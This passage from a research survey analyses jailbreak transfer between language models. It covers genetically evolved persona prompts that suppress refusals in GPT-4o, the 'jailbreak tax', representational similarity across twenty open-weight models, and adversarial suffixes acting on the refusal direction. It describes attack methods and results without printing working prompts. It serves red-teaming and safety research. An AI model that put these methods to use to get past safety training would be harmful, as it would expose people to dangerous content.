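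Some developers train their models against jailbreak templates. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used public safety data that includes jailbreaks collected from real users, and had to remove overlapping prompts from its test. Developers can also add program-generated attacks to such data. A template might therefore work on ten models and fail on an eleventh because only the eleventh's developer had trained against it, even if the eleventh can play the character just as well.

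The results of Chao and colleagues allow a rough check for this. They also tried ten of the most successful templates from Jailbreak Chat, which worked on average 56% of the time on Vicuna and 3% on GPT-4. Even if every success on GPT-4 was also a success on Vicuna, only about 5% (3 ÷ 56) of the Vicuna successes carried over, compared with 27% for the new prompts that PAIR wrote against Vicuna. On GPT-3.5, at most 36% of the human templates' successes carried over, compared with 52% of PAIR's.

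OpenAI may have trained its models against well-known templates, which would explain that difference. The difference isn't proof of such training, because PAIR also fits each prompt to a particular request, which might help the prompt transfer. The Gemini results don't show which kind of prompt transfers better, since up to 30% of the human templates' successes could have carried over and 25% of PAIR's did. Llama-2 and the Claude models resisted both kinds, so their defences must have covered more than a few well-known templates.

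Uneven safety training can't fully explain why the best template varies between models, however, because it also varies between models that had the same safety training. Chang and colleagues trained 150 small models. They pretrained three models on each of 25 versions of the pretraining data, then gave two copies of each pretrained model the same safety training. They measured how often each model failed to refuse thousands of jailbreak prompts, including 91 human-written templates. When two models differed only in the order of their post-training examples, the same template worked best on both in 67% of pairs. When the models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, this fell to 27%.

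Twenty-seven per cent is still far above the roughly 1% expected by chance, and strong prompts in general transferred well. The researchers took the tenth of prompts that most often got past one model's refusals and tried them on models with different pretraining data. The prompts got past those models' refusals about 92% as often as they had the first model's. But when a program picks the single best template for one model, that template's success is partly an accident of the model's training. Some of its advantage should disappear on another model, even if both were trained on the same books and learned the same characters.

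The experiment measured refusals rather than harmful content, and the models were very small by current standards. They all learned to refuse from the same examples, which could make the same prompts work on many of them. A better test of shared characters would start with text that has never circulated as a jailbreak. The genetic search by Zhang and colleagues does this, starting with descriptions of people from novels and films.

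## Persona prompts evolved by selection

Zhang and colleagues began their search with 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films, which earlier researchers had used to test how faithfully chatbots play such roles. GPT-4o removed names and background, leaving descriptions of personality that were unrelated to any particular harmful request. After 40 generations of selection, the best personas nearly eliminated refusals in two OpenAI models. Yet the models gave hardly any more harmful answers to plain harmful requests than before.

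### How the search worked

In each generation, a program picked five random pairs of personas and had a language model blend each pair into one. It also picked five single personas for the language model to reword, lengthen or shorten. The program then tried the ten new personas on the target with 200 jailbreak prompts, and a classifier counted the refusals. Only the personas with the lowest refusal rates survived:

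next generation = the best 35 of (35 old + 5 blended + 5 altered).

Forty generations produced 400 new personas and took about four and a half hours. Zhang and colleagues ran the search on GPT-4o-mini and on GPT-4o, and kept the best persona from each run. They tested these two personas on 520 direct requests from AdvBench and 1,200 prompts from TrustLLM, a benchmark whose prompts are already jailbreaks. The search had not used any of these requests.

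Nearly all of the drop in GPT-4o's refusals came from selection. The best of the 35 original characters lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on AdvBench from 98.7% to 47.5%, but lowered GPT-4o's only from 99.2% to 93.7%. On TrustLLM, GPT-4o refused slightly more often with the best original character (92.0%) than with none (90.9%). GPT-4o can certainly play a film character, so being able to play one evidently wasn't enough to stop it from refusing.

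### Refusals fell, but harm hardly rose

GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply contained harmful content.

| Target | Requests | Refusal rate, without → with persona | Attack success rate, without → with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AdvBench | 99.2% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 4.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | AdvBench | 98.7% → 1.3% | 4.8% → 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | TrustLLM | 90.9% → 2.2% | 25.7% → 33.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | TrustLLM | 84.8% → 3.4% | 22.5% → 28.8% |

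On AdvBench, GPT-4o-mini refused in 513 of 520 replies without the persona and in 7 with it, while its harmful replies rose from 25 to 26. GPT-4o's refusals fell from 516 to 4, and its harmful replies rose from 19 to 23.

With the persona, at least 493 of GPT-4o's 520 replies were neither refusals nor harmful. Zhang and colleagues call such replies deflections, meaning that the model avoids the harmful content without openly declining. The old sailor's remark about his captain's signature would count as one.

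The search selected only for fewer refusals, so nothing in it prevented this outcome. Zhang and colleagues chose refusals as the measure because the classifier was quicker and cheaper to run than the judge.

The totals are nearly flat, but the number of harmful replies without a refusal rose slightly. Without a persona, GPT-4o refused in 516 of 520 replies, so at most four of its 19 harmful replies contained no refusal. With the persona, at least 19 harmful replies contained none. The same calculation for GPT-4o-mini gives a rise from at most 7 to at least 19. If the labels are right, the personas produced some additional compliance, though in no more than about one reply in twenty.

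The judge could also have missed some harmful answers given in character. When Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that wraps requests in layers of science fiction, one automated judge counted no successes in 150 cases, while another counted 56. Zhang and colleagues also had their judge rate harm from 1 to 5, and GPT-4o's average on AdvBench rose from 1.10 to 1.42. That is still near the bottom of the scale, but the increase is clearer than the one in the attack success rate.

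A reply that avoids harm without refusing is sometimes what developers want. *HumorReject* (2025) describes a defence that answers harmful requests with humour. It uses separate judges for refusal and safety, and a joke or change of subject counts as safe if it doesn't make the harmful act seem acceptable. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company trained GPT-5 with the reward

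reward = helpfulness × safety,

where both scores run from 0 to 1. An unsafe reply earns nothing however helpful it is, while a safe reply earns more if it offers general information or a useful alternative. On a model with this training, a low refusal rate is not in itself a sign of weak safeguards.

### Selecting for harm instead

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search on GPT-4o-mini by attack success rate, keeping the personas that most often drew harmful replies. On TrustLLM, the resulting persona had an attack success rate of 45.1%, compared with 28.8% for the persona selected to reduce refusals and 22.5% for no persona. The model also refused much more often with the new persona, 23.7% of the time instead of 3.4%.

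Of the personas found by the two searches, the one that did more to unlock harmful content left seven times as many refusals in place, which suggests that refusing and withholding help are different things inside the model. The result also makes it unlikely that GPT-4o-mini had deflected only because it had no harmful information to give. Some of the increase in harmful content may be an artefact, because GPT-4o-mini judged the replies during both the search and the final test, and a search guided by a judge can find personas whose replies the judge mistakes for harmful.

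### Empty jailbreaks and the jailbreak tax

Souly and colleagues warned in 2024 that many reported jailbreaks stopped the model from refusing but gave the attacker nothing useful. For example, one team had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time, and illustrated this with the opening of a reply that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full replies, they found them mostly uninformative or incoherent.

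Souly and colleagues found that refusals are a poor guide even to which attacks are more harmful. Across 17 jailbreak methods, the ranking based on refusal phrases had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the methods that looked best by refusals tended to be worse at producing harmful content. Zhang and colleagues detected refusals with a trained classifier instead of a list of phrases, but their first search still rewarded personas for avoiding refusals.

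The choice of test requests can also make results misleading. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, and that others are too vague for the answers to be graded. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests that leading models refused and that call for specific, checkable information. To keep the answers from being dangerous, they chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour.

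A reply can be empty because the model is unwilling to help or because the jailbreak has made it less able to. Souly and colleagues tested the second possibility by giving jailbreak prompts to Dolphin, a model trained to answer harmful requests, so that unwillingness could not explain any drop in quality. They also gave GPT-4o ordinary exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were most effective at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

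Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more exactly. Few people can tell good bomb instructions from bad ones, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy.

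Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model answered. Llama-3.1-70B normally solved 93.9% of the school problems. Under PAIR, the tax (the relative drop in accuracy) was as high as 91%, so only about 8% of the answers were right. Some other methods had a tax close to zero, which shows that getting past refusals doesn't have to reduce accuracy. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax, and the tax was no lower for larger Llama models than for smaller ones.

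More recent models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using scientific multiple-choice questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. With jailbreaks based on role-play or inserted instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 already lost less than 10%. The loss is more strongly related to capability here than among the Llama models, partly because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which weaker models often failed to decode. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

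The results under the evolved personas are more likely to reflect the models' unwillingness than a loss of ability. The personas left the wording of the AdvBench requests unchanged, so the models didn't have to decode anything or recover a question that an attacker had rewritten. The harm-selected persona also elicited considerably more from GPT-4o-mini than the refusal-selected one did. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also tested the models on ordinary exam questions under each persona.

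### Transfer to other models

Zhang and colleagues then tested the evolved personas on models not used in the search. They tried the GPT-4o-mini persona on three models and the GPT-4o persona on DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model.

| Persona evolved on → tried on | AdvBench refusals | AdvBench attack success | TrustLLM refusals | TrustLLM attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini → GPT-4o | 99.2% → 1.5% | 3.7% → 4.8% | 90.9% → 18.6% | 25.7% → 25.9% |
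| GPT-4o-mini → Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6% → 24.6% | 0.2% → 9.6% | 87.6% → 37.1% | 24.9% → 41.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini → Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% → 87.5% | 4.6% → 5.6% | 93.4% → 74.7% | 24.0% → 36.4% |
| GPT-4o → DeepSeek-V3 | 98.7% → 62.7% | 1.9% → 3.3% | 84.4% → 29.1% | 31.4% → 35.7% |

The evolved personas also raised the success rates of other attacks on these models. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the personas "target fundamental vulnerabilities in LLM refusal mechanisms" rather than weaknesses of particular models.

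The personas' results varied too much between models to fit that claim well. On AdvBench, one persona cut refusals by 98 percentage points on GPT-4o, 75 on Qwen and only 12 on Llama. The largest effect was on a model from the same developer as the one used in the search. All four targets refused less, so they share some weakness, but its size depended heavily on the model.

Llama resisted one persona but might still be vulnerable to others. GPT-4o resisted all 35 original characters, yet after 40 generations it hardly refused. A search run directly on Llama might have found a similarly effective persona. The models would then share a general weakness to evolved personas, but exploiting it would take a different persona for each model. The experiment used only one persona per source model, so it can't show whether this is the case.

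Which model was most affected also depends on whether transfer is measured by refusals or by harm. On TrustLLM, the GPT-4o-mini persona lowered GPT-4o's refusals by 72 points but raised attack success by only 0.2 points. On Llama, refusals fell by just 19 points and attack success rose by 12, while on Qwen refusals fell by 51 and attack success rose by 17. GPT-4o seems to have given harmless replies in almost all the cases where it stopped refusing, while the two open models more often gave harmful ones.

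Part of this difference could come from scoring errors that vary between models, the problem Chouldechova and colleagues describe. A classifier that recognizes one model's standard apologies may miss another model's refusals, especially if that model refuses while staying in character.

### New values or new manners

These results could mean that the persona replaced the Assistant's values, so the model spoke as someone with fewer scruples. They could instead mean that the Assistant kept its values and the persona changed only how it refused, for example with an evasive joke instead of a formal apology.

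The AdvBench results for the two OpenAI models and GPT-4o's TrustLLM result with the transferred persona favour the second reading. Hundreds of refusals disappeared, but almost none of the responses that replaced them were harmful. The results for the harm-selected persona and the rises in attack success on Qwen and Llama give more support to the first reading.

One defence that Zhang and colleagues tried was a short reminder in the system prompt that the model knows right from wrong and won't easily adopt a bad persona. It raised GPT-4o's refusals on AdvBench from 0.8% to 48.5%. The persona can't have removed the Assistant's standards very thoroughly if a reminder brought back so many refusals. On GPT-4o-mini, though, it raised them only from 1.3% to 5.0%. They also had GPT-4o paraphrase the personas, which raised refusals to 26.7% on GPT-4o and 30.2% on GPT-4o-mini. A faithful paraphrase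 describes the same character, so part of the personas' effect must have come from their wording.

Studies of models' internals show that the second reading is at least possible. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes text) of three open models. They found one pattern that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and another that distinguishes refused requests from accepted ones. They then asked the models whether various harmless requests could cause harm. The models began to answer yes when the researchers strengthened the harmfulness pattern, but generally still answered "No" when they strengthened the refusal pattern instead. *HARC* (2026) describes a similar separation in five model families.

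A jailbreak can suppress refusal even when the model still represents the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that uses only a model's internal representation of harmfulness. It flagged every successful template jailbreak on two Llama models but only 53.5% of those on Qwen2. Many of the templates seem to have changed Qwen2's representation of the request's harmfulness as well as whether it refused. The test used GPTFuzzer-style templates rather than evolved personas, which could behave differently.

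Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, produced a gap similar to Zhang's by altering activations instead of prompts. When they pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona, its refusal rate on the StrongREJECT requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. But only 42.2% of the replies counted as real compliance. Another 56.2% were degenerate, a label that covers incoherent text and partial leaks. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computed a decision to refuse, but the persona kept that decision from affecting the reply.

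Other evidence suggests that a persona can sometimes affect more than a model's manners. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), researchers forced a model under a role-play attack to begin its reply with a refusal, but as it continued, the persona in the prompt pulled the reply back towards the harmful answer. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) supports both readings. A model prompted to be evil complied with none of the most harmful requests, so the prompt alone had not displaced the Assistant's refusals. After researchers changed the model's activations in a way that strengthened whichever persona was active, the evil persona complied with 95% of those requests, compared with 45% for the default Assistant.

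A persona's effect may also be temporary. *Persistent Personas* found that the refusal rates of models with assigned personas moved back towards the ordinary rate as the conversation went on. Zhang and colleagues scored only the first reply, when the persona's effect is probably strongest.

A third possibility is that the model did take on a different character, but a decent one. Most characters in novels would not help a stranger build a bomb, and few would decline in an AI assistant's stock phrases. A model that had fully taken on such a character would refuse less without doing more harm, as GPT-4o did on AdvBench. A low attack success rate therefore can't show that the model was still acting as the Assistant.

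Testing the evolved personas on harmless requests would help to separate these possibilities. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that has the same topic and form, and puts both inside the same role-play. If an evolved persona made GPT-4o just as evasive about the harmless requests, its deflections would be weak evidence about anyone's values, because the persona would be bad at answering questions in general. If GPT-4o deflected only the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones normally, it would still be distinguishing between the two.

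## Transfer measured among twenty open-weight models

Zhang and colleagues tried their evolved personas on only four other models, too few to show what makes an attack transfer. Angell and colleagues ran one large set of jailbreaks on 20 models and found that models with similar internal representations tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks. They concluded that jailbreaks exploit something in the way models represent text. If that is right, transfer could indicate that different models learned similar things in pretraining, possibly including similar characters.

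### Two million replies

All 20 models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download them and record their activations. Seven belong to the Llama 3 series, seven to Gemma and six to Qwen2.5, and they range from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The attacks came from the StrongREJECT collection, which applies 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests:

33 × 313 = 10,329 inputs.

Each model answered every input ten times, for a total of more than two million replies. GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 0 to 1 with the rule of Souly and colleagues.

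Pairing each of the 20 models as a source with each of the other 19 as a target gives 380 ordered pairs. Every model received the same inputs, and no program fitted them to a source model in the way that AutoDAN fitted prompts to Vicuna. In the main experiment, "transfer" from a Llama model to a Qwen model means only that the inputs that did well on the first also did well on the second.

Angell and colleagues gave each input two scores on each model:

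- strength = the average score of the ten replies
- success = the highest score among the ten replies

If nine replies are refusals that score 0 and the tenth is a full answer that scores 1, the strength is 0.1 and the success is 1. The ten scores ranged from 0 to 1 for nearly a fifth of the inputs, so a researcher who collected only one reply per input would have recorded many working attacks as failures.

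Even ten replies per request are too few to reliably detect rare harmful ones. In a talk about the research, Angell (2026) called ten "nowhere near enough" and described newer measurements with 10,000 replies to each request. Some plain requests, with no jailbreak, drew a harmful reply about once in several thousand attempts.

### Comparing two models from the inside

Researchers can compare two models by checking which prompts produce similar activations in each. They can't compare the activations number by number, because the networks differ in size, and even in two networks of the same size, the seventh number in one has no particular connection with the seventh in the other.

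Angell and colleagues gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the end of each one, just before the reply. For each prompt they listed the 100 others with the closest activations. These lists make up a nearest-neighbour graph, in which an arrow runs from each prompt to each of its neighbours. The similarity of two models is the overlap of their graphs:

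similarity = arrows in both graphs ÷ arrows in at least one graph.

Here is a case with four prompts and one neighbour each:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe for soup | Recipe for stew | Recipe for stew |
| Recipe for stew | Recipe for soup | Recipe for soup |
| Poem about rain | Song about stew | Song about stew |
| Song about stew | Poem about rain | Recipe for stew |

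The models differ only on the song, which model A puts with the other verse and model B puts with the other stew. Three arrows appear in both graphs and five appear in at least one, so the similarity is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

With 100 neighbours per prompt, a similarity of 0.28 means two models have about 44 neighbours in common on average, and 0.5 means about 67. If the models arranged the prompts at random, they would have about one in common. Angell and colleagues rarely saw a similarity above 0.5.

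Huh and colleagues devised the measure in 2024 to test the platonic representation hypothesis. This holds that models trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different media are converging on one statistical model of reality. If they are, and if similar models share jailbreaks, attacks should transfer more easily as models improve. Angell and colleagues think their results fit the hypothesis, but they tested only whether pairs of models that are more alike today share more jailbreaks.

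### What similarity predicted

Angell and colleagues measured transfer from a source model to a target model with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). They counted an attack as successful if its best reply scored at least 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that failed on the target. An AUROC of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success on the target no better than chance, and 1 means perfect prediction.

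Transfer, measured by AUROC, was strong between every pair of very similar models. It varied widely between dissimilar models, and some of those pairs had an AUROC as high as the similar pairs. Angell described the overall correlation between similarity and transfer as loose.

Unlike the transfer rates in earlier studies, AUROC depends only on the order of the attacks. Suppose only ten of the 10,329 inputs succeed against a target, and those ten are the strongest on the source. The AUROC is then 1, although 99.9% of the inputs failed. A high score therefore means that the two models are vulnerable to the same attacks, but it does not measure how vulnerable either model is.

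The statistic can also be high because some of the 33 strategies are better than others regardless of the model. If a clumsy cipher fails on every model and a fluent rewriting works fairly well on every model, a strategy's strength on any source will predict its success on any target. This could be why some pairs of dissimilar models scored so high.

Model families complicate the result further. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions, which reduces the 380 ordered pairs to 190, and 57 of those are pairs within one family. These tended to be the most similar pairs. Models in a family often share pretraining data, and developers sometimes train the smaller ones on the outputs of the larger. Models in a family probably share much of their safety training too, which could give them the same weaknesses regardless of how similar their representations are.

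For models with at least 14 billion parameters, the correlation was much tighter, close to a straight line. Angell said this was in line with the hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. But only six of the models are that large, which leaves 15 pairs, four of them within a family. The hypothesis also predicts that larger models will be more alike, not that likeness will predict transfer better among them.

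The researchers also chose to record activations 80% of the way through the layers because that depth predicted transfer best. The choice is reasonable, but it probably makes the correlation look somewhat stronger than it would on a new set of models.

### Training one model on another's harmless answers

A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues tried to change the similarity between models and see whether transfer changed too. They used a form of distillation, training one model, the student, on another model's answers to harmless instructions. The training data also included the student's own refusals, to preserve its safeguards, but none of the other model's (the teacher's) responses to harmful requests.

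The students became more like their teachers. The similarity of Qwen2.5-14B to its teacher, Gemma-2-27B, rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which corresponds to an increase from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

Transfer also rose. Among attacks that were strong against the student, average success on the teacher went up in all three pairs, at every cut-off Angell and colleagues tried for "strong". Angell called the gains "a little bit marginal", though they were larger for the pair with the largest models. Nonsense strings made against the trained students also worked better on the teachers than strings made against the original students.

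The teachers did not change, so existing attacks became no more effective against them, but the set of attacks that were strong against the student did change. In an example from Angell's talk, a famous jailbreak that casts the model as an amoral chatbot had a strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen2.5-7B, while Llama-3.1-8B resisted it. After Qwen had learned from Llama's harmless answers, it began to resist the jailbreak too. The jailbreak would then drop off the list of attacks that were strong against Qwen. Since it rarely worked on Llama, the average success of the remaining attacks on Llama would rise, making Qwen a better guide to which attacks work on Llama.

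Angell compared this to experiments on subliminal learning. In one, a model prompted to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists also developed a preference for owls. Qwen might have acquired Llama's resistance in a similarly indirect way.

Qwen's training data also included its own refusals, which might instead have made it more cautious, whichever model wrote the harmless answers. Angell said that without those refusals, this kind of training breaks a model's safeguards. If Qwen became more cautious, fewer attacks would work well against it, and those that did would probably work on most models. A listener asked whether the robustness came from the teacher or was a side effect of the training, and Angell said there wasn't enough evidence to tell. Training the same Qwen model on its own harmless answers, or on those of a teacher with poor defences, would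 help settle the question.

The timing also fits the causal claim a little poorly. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, but the transfer scores did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, while an attack's success depends on the whole network. If so, their similarity score is only a rough proxy for whatever causes transfer.

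The experiment is still the best evidence that the relationship doesn't just reflect shared model families, since each pair combined models from different families. But it covered only three pairs, and the new attacks the researchers made for it were nonsense strings rather than personas.

### Persona-style attacks and ciphers

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) presented a version of the research at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They report that persona-style jailbreaks transferred "far more often" than ciphers, which disguise a request by encoding it or altering its spelling. They infer that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of particular models. Angell added in the talk that persona-based attacks succeeded most often and transferred best, and that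 nonsense strings, like ciphers, did worse.

Angell uses "persona-based" broadly, so this result supports the idea that models share characters less strongly than it first appears to. His main examples are PAIR and a group of persuasion techniques, in which a language model rewrites the request as a hypothetical case, an educational question or something an authority has endorsed. Many of these rewritings are scenarios or arguments that give the target no character to play. Five of the 33 strategies are persuasion techniques, and only a handful cast the model as a particular character.

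The one character attack that Angell discussed in detail, the amoral chatbot, transferred rather badly. It worked very well on three to six of the 20 models, including Qwen2.5-7B and apparently the Gemma 2 models, but was not very strong on the rest. Someone who found it on one of those models would therefore find it equally effective on only two to five of the other 19, or about 11% to 26%. All 20 models could presumably write such a character, since amoral machines are common in fiction. The difference may well come from safety training, especially since this jailbreak is so well known.

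Angell observed that the most successful attacks were also the most transferable, but this pattern could appear even if success on one model did not help to predict success on another. Suppose that persuasion works on 60% of requests and a cipher on 5%, with the requests determined by chance independently for each model. Then 60% of the persuasive prompts that succeed on one model will also succeed on the next, compared with 5% of the cipher prompts, so persuasion would seem to transfer twelve times as well. It would be fairer to compare the transfer rate of each kind of attack with its ordinary success rate on the target model.

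Ciphers can also fail for a reason unrelated to safety: Zhu and colleagues found that weaker models often can't decode them. In one example from Angell, a model misunderstood a request with the vowels removed and gave general information that was of no use to an attacker. Some of the 20 models were very small, so part of the gap between personas and ciphers may exist because some models couldn't read the ciphers. That part would shrink as models improve.

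Angell guesses that persona-based jailbreaks work because developers train models to be both helpful and harmless, and these prompts make the two aims conflict in a way that favors helpfulness. If so, the prompts would transfer even between models that had learned quite different characters, since nearly all developers train for both aims.

### Why attacks in text transfer

Text attacks often transfer between models, but image attacks hardly do. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* reports tests on more than 40 models that accept images and text. The researchers could alter an image to jailbreak one model, but the same image had little or no effect on the others.

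In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) attribute the contrast to where an attack enters the network. Different models can take the same text as input, but each converts it into internal numbers in its own way. An attack on the text can therefore affect many models similarly, but an attack on one model's internal numbers usually fails on another. They argue that image attacks behave more like attacks on internal numbers, because each vision-language model also has its own way of converting pictures into those numbers.

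Suppose model A represents every prompt by two numbers, (a, b), and outputs the first. Model B stores the same numbers in the opposite order, (b, a), and outputs the second, so the two models always give the same output. If a change in the wording raises a by 3, both outputs rise by 3, and the attack transfers perfectly. But if an attacker directly adds 3 to the first number inside model A, A's output rises by 3. The same operation inside model B adds 3 to b, which has no effect on B's output.

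Gupta and colleagues prove the general case. Let the first model's output be w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x, and w holds the weight it gives to each number. A second model computes the same output from a transformed representation. An attacker adds δ to the internal numbers of both. The first model's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where the matrix Q describes how the two internal codes differ. These are equal only if the codes line up in the right way. If Q is a random rotation, the second effect is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one, and its average size relative to the first is about

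√(2 ÷ (πH)),

where H is the number of internal dimensions. For H = 4,096, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 1.2%.

Experiments on real language models gave similar results. Gupta and colleagues made attacks out of numbers fed directly into a model in place of words. These jailbroke the model they were made for but had almost no effect on most others of the same width. They did transfer between models whose internal representations were closely aligned, and *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* proposes that this alignment determines whether an attack transfers. Gupta and colleagues also tested text-only attacks on 16 vision-language models. They made nonsense strings against two models at a time and tried them on the other 14. A single string could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests, depending on the model. Strings tended to work better on models built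 from the same family of language model, while sharing a vision component made little or no difference.

This account helps to explain why Angell and colleagues found strong transfer between some dissimilar models. In the example with two numbers, swapping the order leaves the distances between prompts unchanged, so the models' nearest-neighbour graphs are identical and their similarity is 1. Now suppose that model B also stores b at a thousand times its original size. Its output is still a, so every attack in text still transfers perfectly. But b now almost entirely determines which prompts are neighbours in B, so the similarity could be very low. Two models can therefore respond to text in the same way while representing it very differently.

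The same reasoning applies to persona prompts, since they are also text attacks. If two models respond alike to the description of a ruthless character, a persona prompt will transfer between them whether or not they represent that character in similar ways. Transfer is evidence of similar behaviour, and inferring similar representations from that behaviour requires a further step.

### What makes a nonsense string transfer

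In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for internal signs that an attack would carry over to new requests or new models. They studied the kind of nonsense strings that Zou and colleagues invented. They had 10,000 strings for each of two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, from 100 runs of the search on each of 100 harmful requests. They also had one string per request for Vicuna and Llama-2.

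Their analysis relies on what earlier researchers named the refusal direction. This is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average activation on harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. Ball and colleagues found that three quantities went with successful transfer:

- how far the request alone lies along the refusal direction (the less far, the easier the request is to jailbreak)
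- how far the string pushes the activations back along that direction
- how far the string moves the activations sideways, at right angles to that direction

Suppose the refusal direction is the horizontal axis of a graph. A request alone is at (5, 2), and adding a string moves it to (1, 5). The push is the horizontal change, 5 − 1 = 4, and the sideways shift is the vertical change, 5 − 2 = 3. A string that moved the request only to (4, 2) would have a push of 1 and no sideways shift, and would be less likely to work on other requests.

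Similarity in meaning between requests mattered much less. It only weakly predicted whether a string made for one request, such as a question about burglary, would also work on another. On Qwen and Llama-3.2, the standardised effect was between 0.09 and 0.25, which Ball and colleagues class as small.

Strings made against Llama-3.2, the better defended of these two models, worked more often on Qwen than strings made against Qwen did on Llama-3.2. AutoDAN's prompts had shown the same pattern between Llama-2 and Vicuna. Similarity alone can't explain this asymmetry, and the main comparison by Angell and colleagues can't show it because it averages the two directions for each pair. A string that overcomes strong defences may be more than strong enough to overcome weaker ones, which would fit their finding that an attack's strength matters as well as the models' similarity.

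It is unclear how much of this applies to personas. Angell thinks that nonsense strings work by suppressing the refusal direction but that persona-based jailbreaks are more complicated. In Angell's view, researchers have struggled to find the mechanism behind jailbreaks because there are several. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) raises the opposite possibility, that different types of attack exploit a common mechanism inside a model. If so, a persona and a nonsense string could transfer for the same reason, and that reason would have little to do with the character the persona describes.

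### Ordinary instructions instead of characters

The main weakness of the 20-model experiment as evidence about shared characters is that its similarity scores came entirely from ordinary instructions. Two models could be alike in how they group recipes but differ greatly in what they have learned about con artists, or the reverse.

This problem is worse because Angell and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, after the marker that opens the Assistant's turn. They therefore compared how 20 post-trained models prepare to answer everyday requests as the Assistant. Similar post-training could make those activations alike even if the models' other characters had little in common. Training a student model on a teacher's harmless answers might likewise teach it the manner of the teacher's Assistant without affecting how it plays other characters.

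A listener at the talk raised the related objection that a Llama model would represent ordinary prompts in almost the same way before and after refusal training, but would behave completely differently when asked for something harmful. Angell accepted that such counterexamples exist, but argued that harmless prompts make for a harder test, so a correlation found with them is more impressive. This is a fair defence of the claim that general similarity has something to do with transfer. It doesn't support the narrower claim about characters, because harmless prompts are the wrong material for testing it.

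Researchers could test for shared characters better by using the same method with a few thousand character descriptions in place of the instructions, then comparing the models' graphs. The case for shared characters would be much stronger if most models put the smuggler near the pirate and the judge near the headmistress, and if the pairs of models whose graphs agreed most also shared the most persona attacks. Lu and colleagues came closer to this by recording activations while three models were playing characters.

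## Characters mapped inside three model families

Lu and colleagues recorded activations while three open-weight models played hundreds of characters. The models were Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, none of which is a frontier model. In each model, the main difference between characters was how closely they resembled the default Assistant. The other differences between characters were much less similar across the three models.

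### From a role to a point in space

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to help them list 275 roles, from *gamer* and *consultant* to *oracle* and *hive*, and to write five instructions for playing each one. Each model then answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, giving 1,200 replies per role. The questions allow answers to vary by role. For example, one asks what the speaker thinks of people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomat would answer differently from someone bitter.

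GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the model had played its role fully, partly or not at all in each reply. In a partly played reply, the model still called itself an AI but showed some of the role's traits. For each role, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over all the words of the fully played replies. This average is the role's vector, which has thousands of dimensions. They computed a separate vector from the partly played replies, so one role could have two vectors. After they dropped roles with too few usable replies, they had 377 vectors for Llama, 448 for Gemma and 463 for Qwen.

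Nobody can look at hundreds of points in thousands of dimensions, so Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. Imagine that a model used only two numbers for each character:

| Character | First number | Second number |
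|---|---|---|
| Judge | 4 | 2 |
| Teacher | 2 | 1 |
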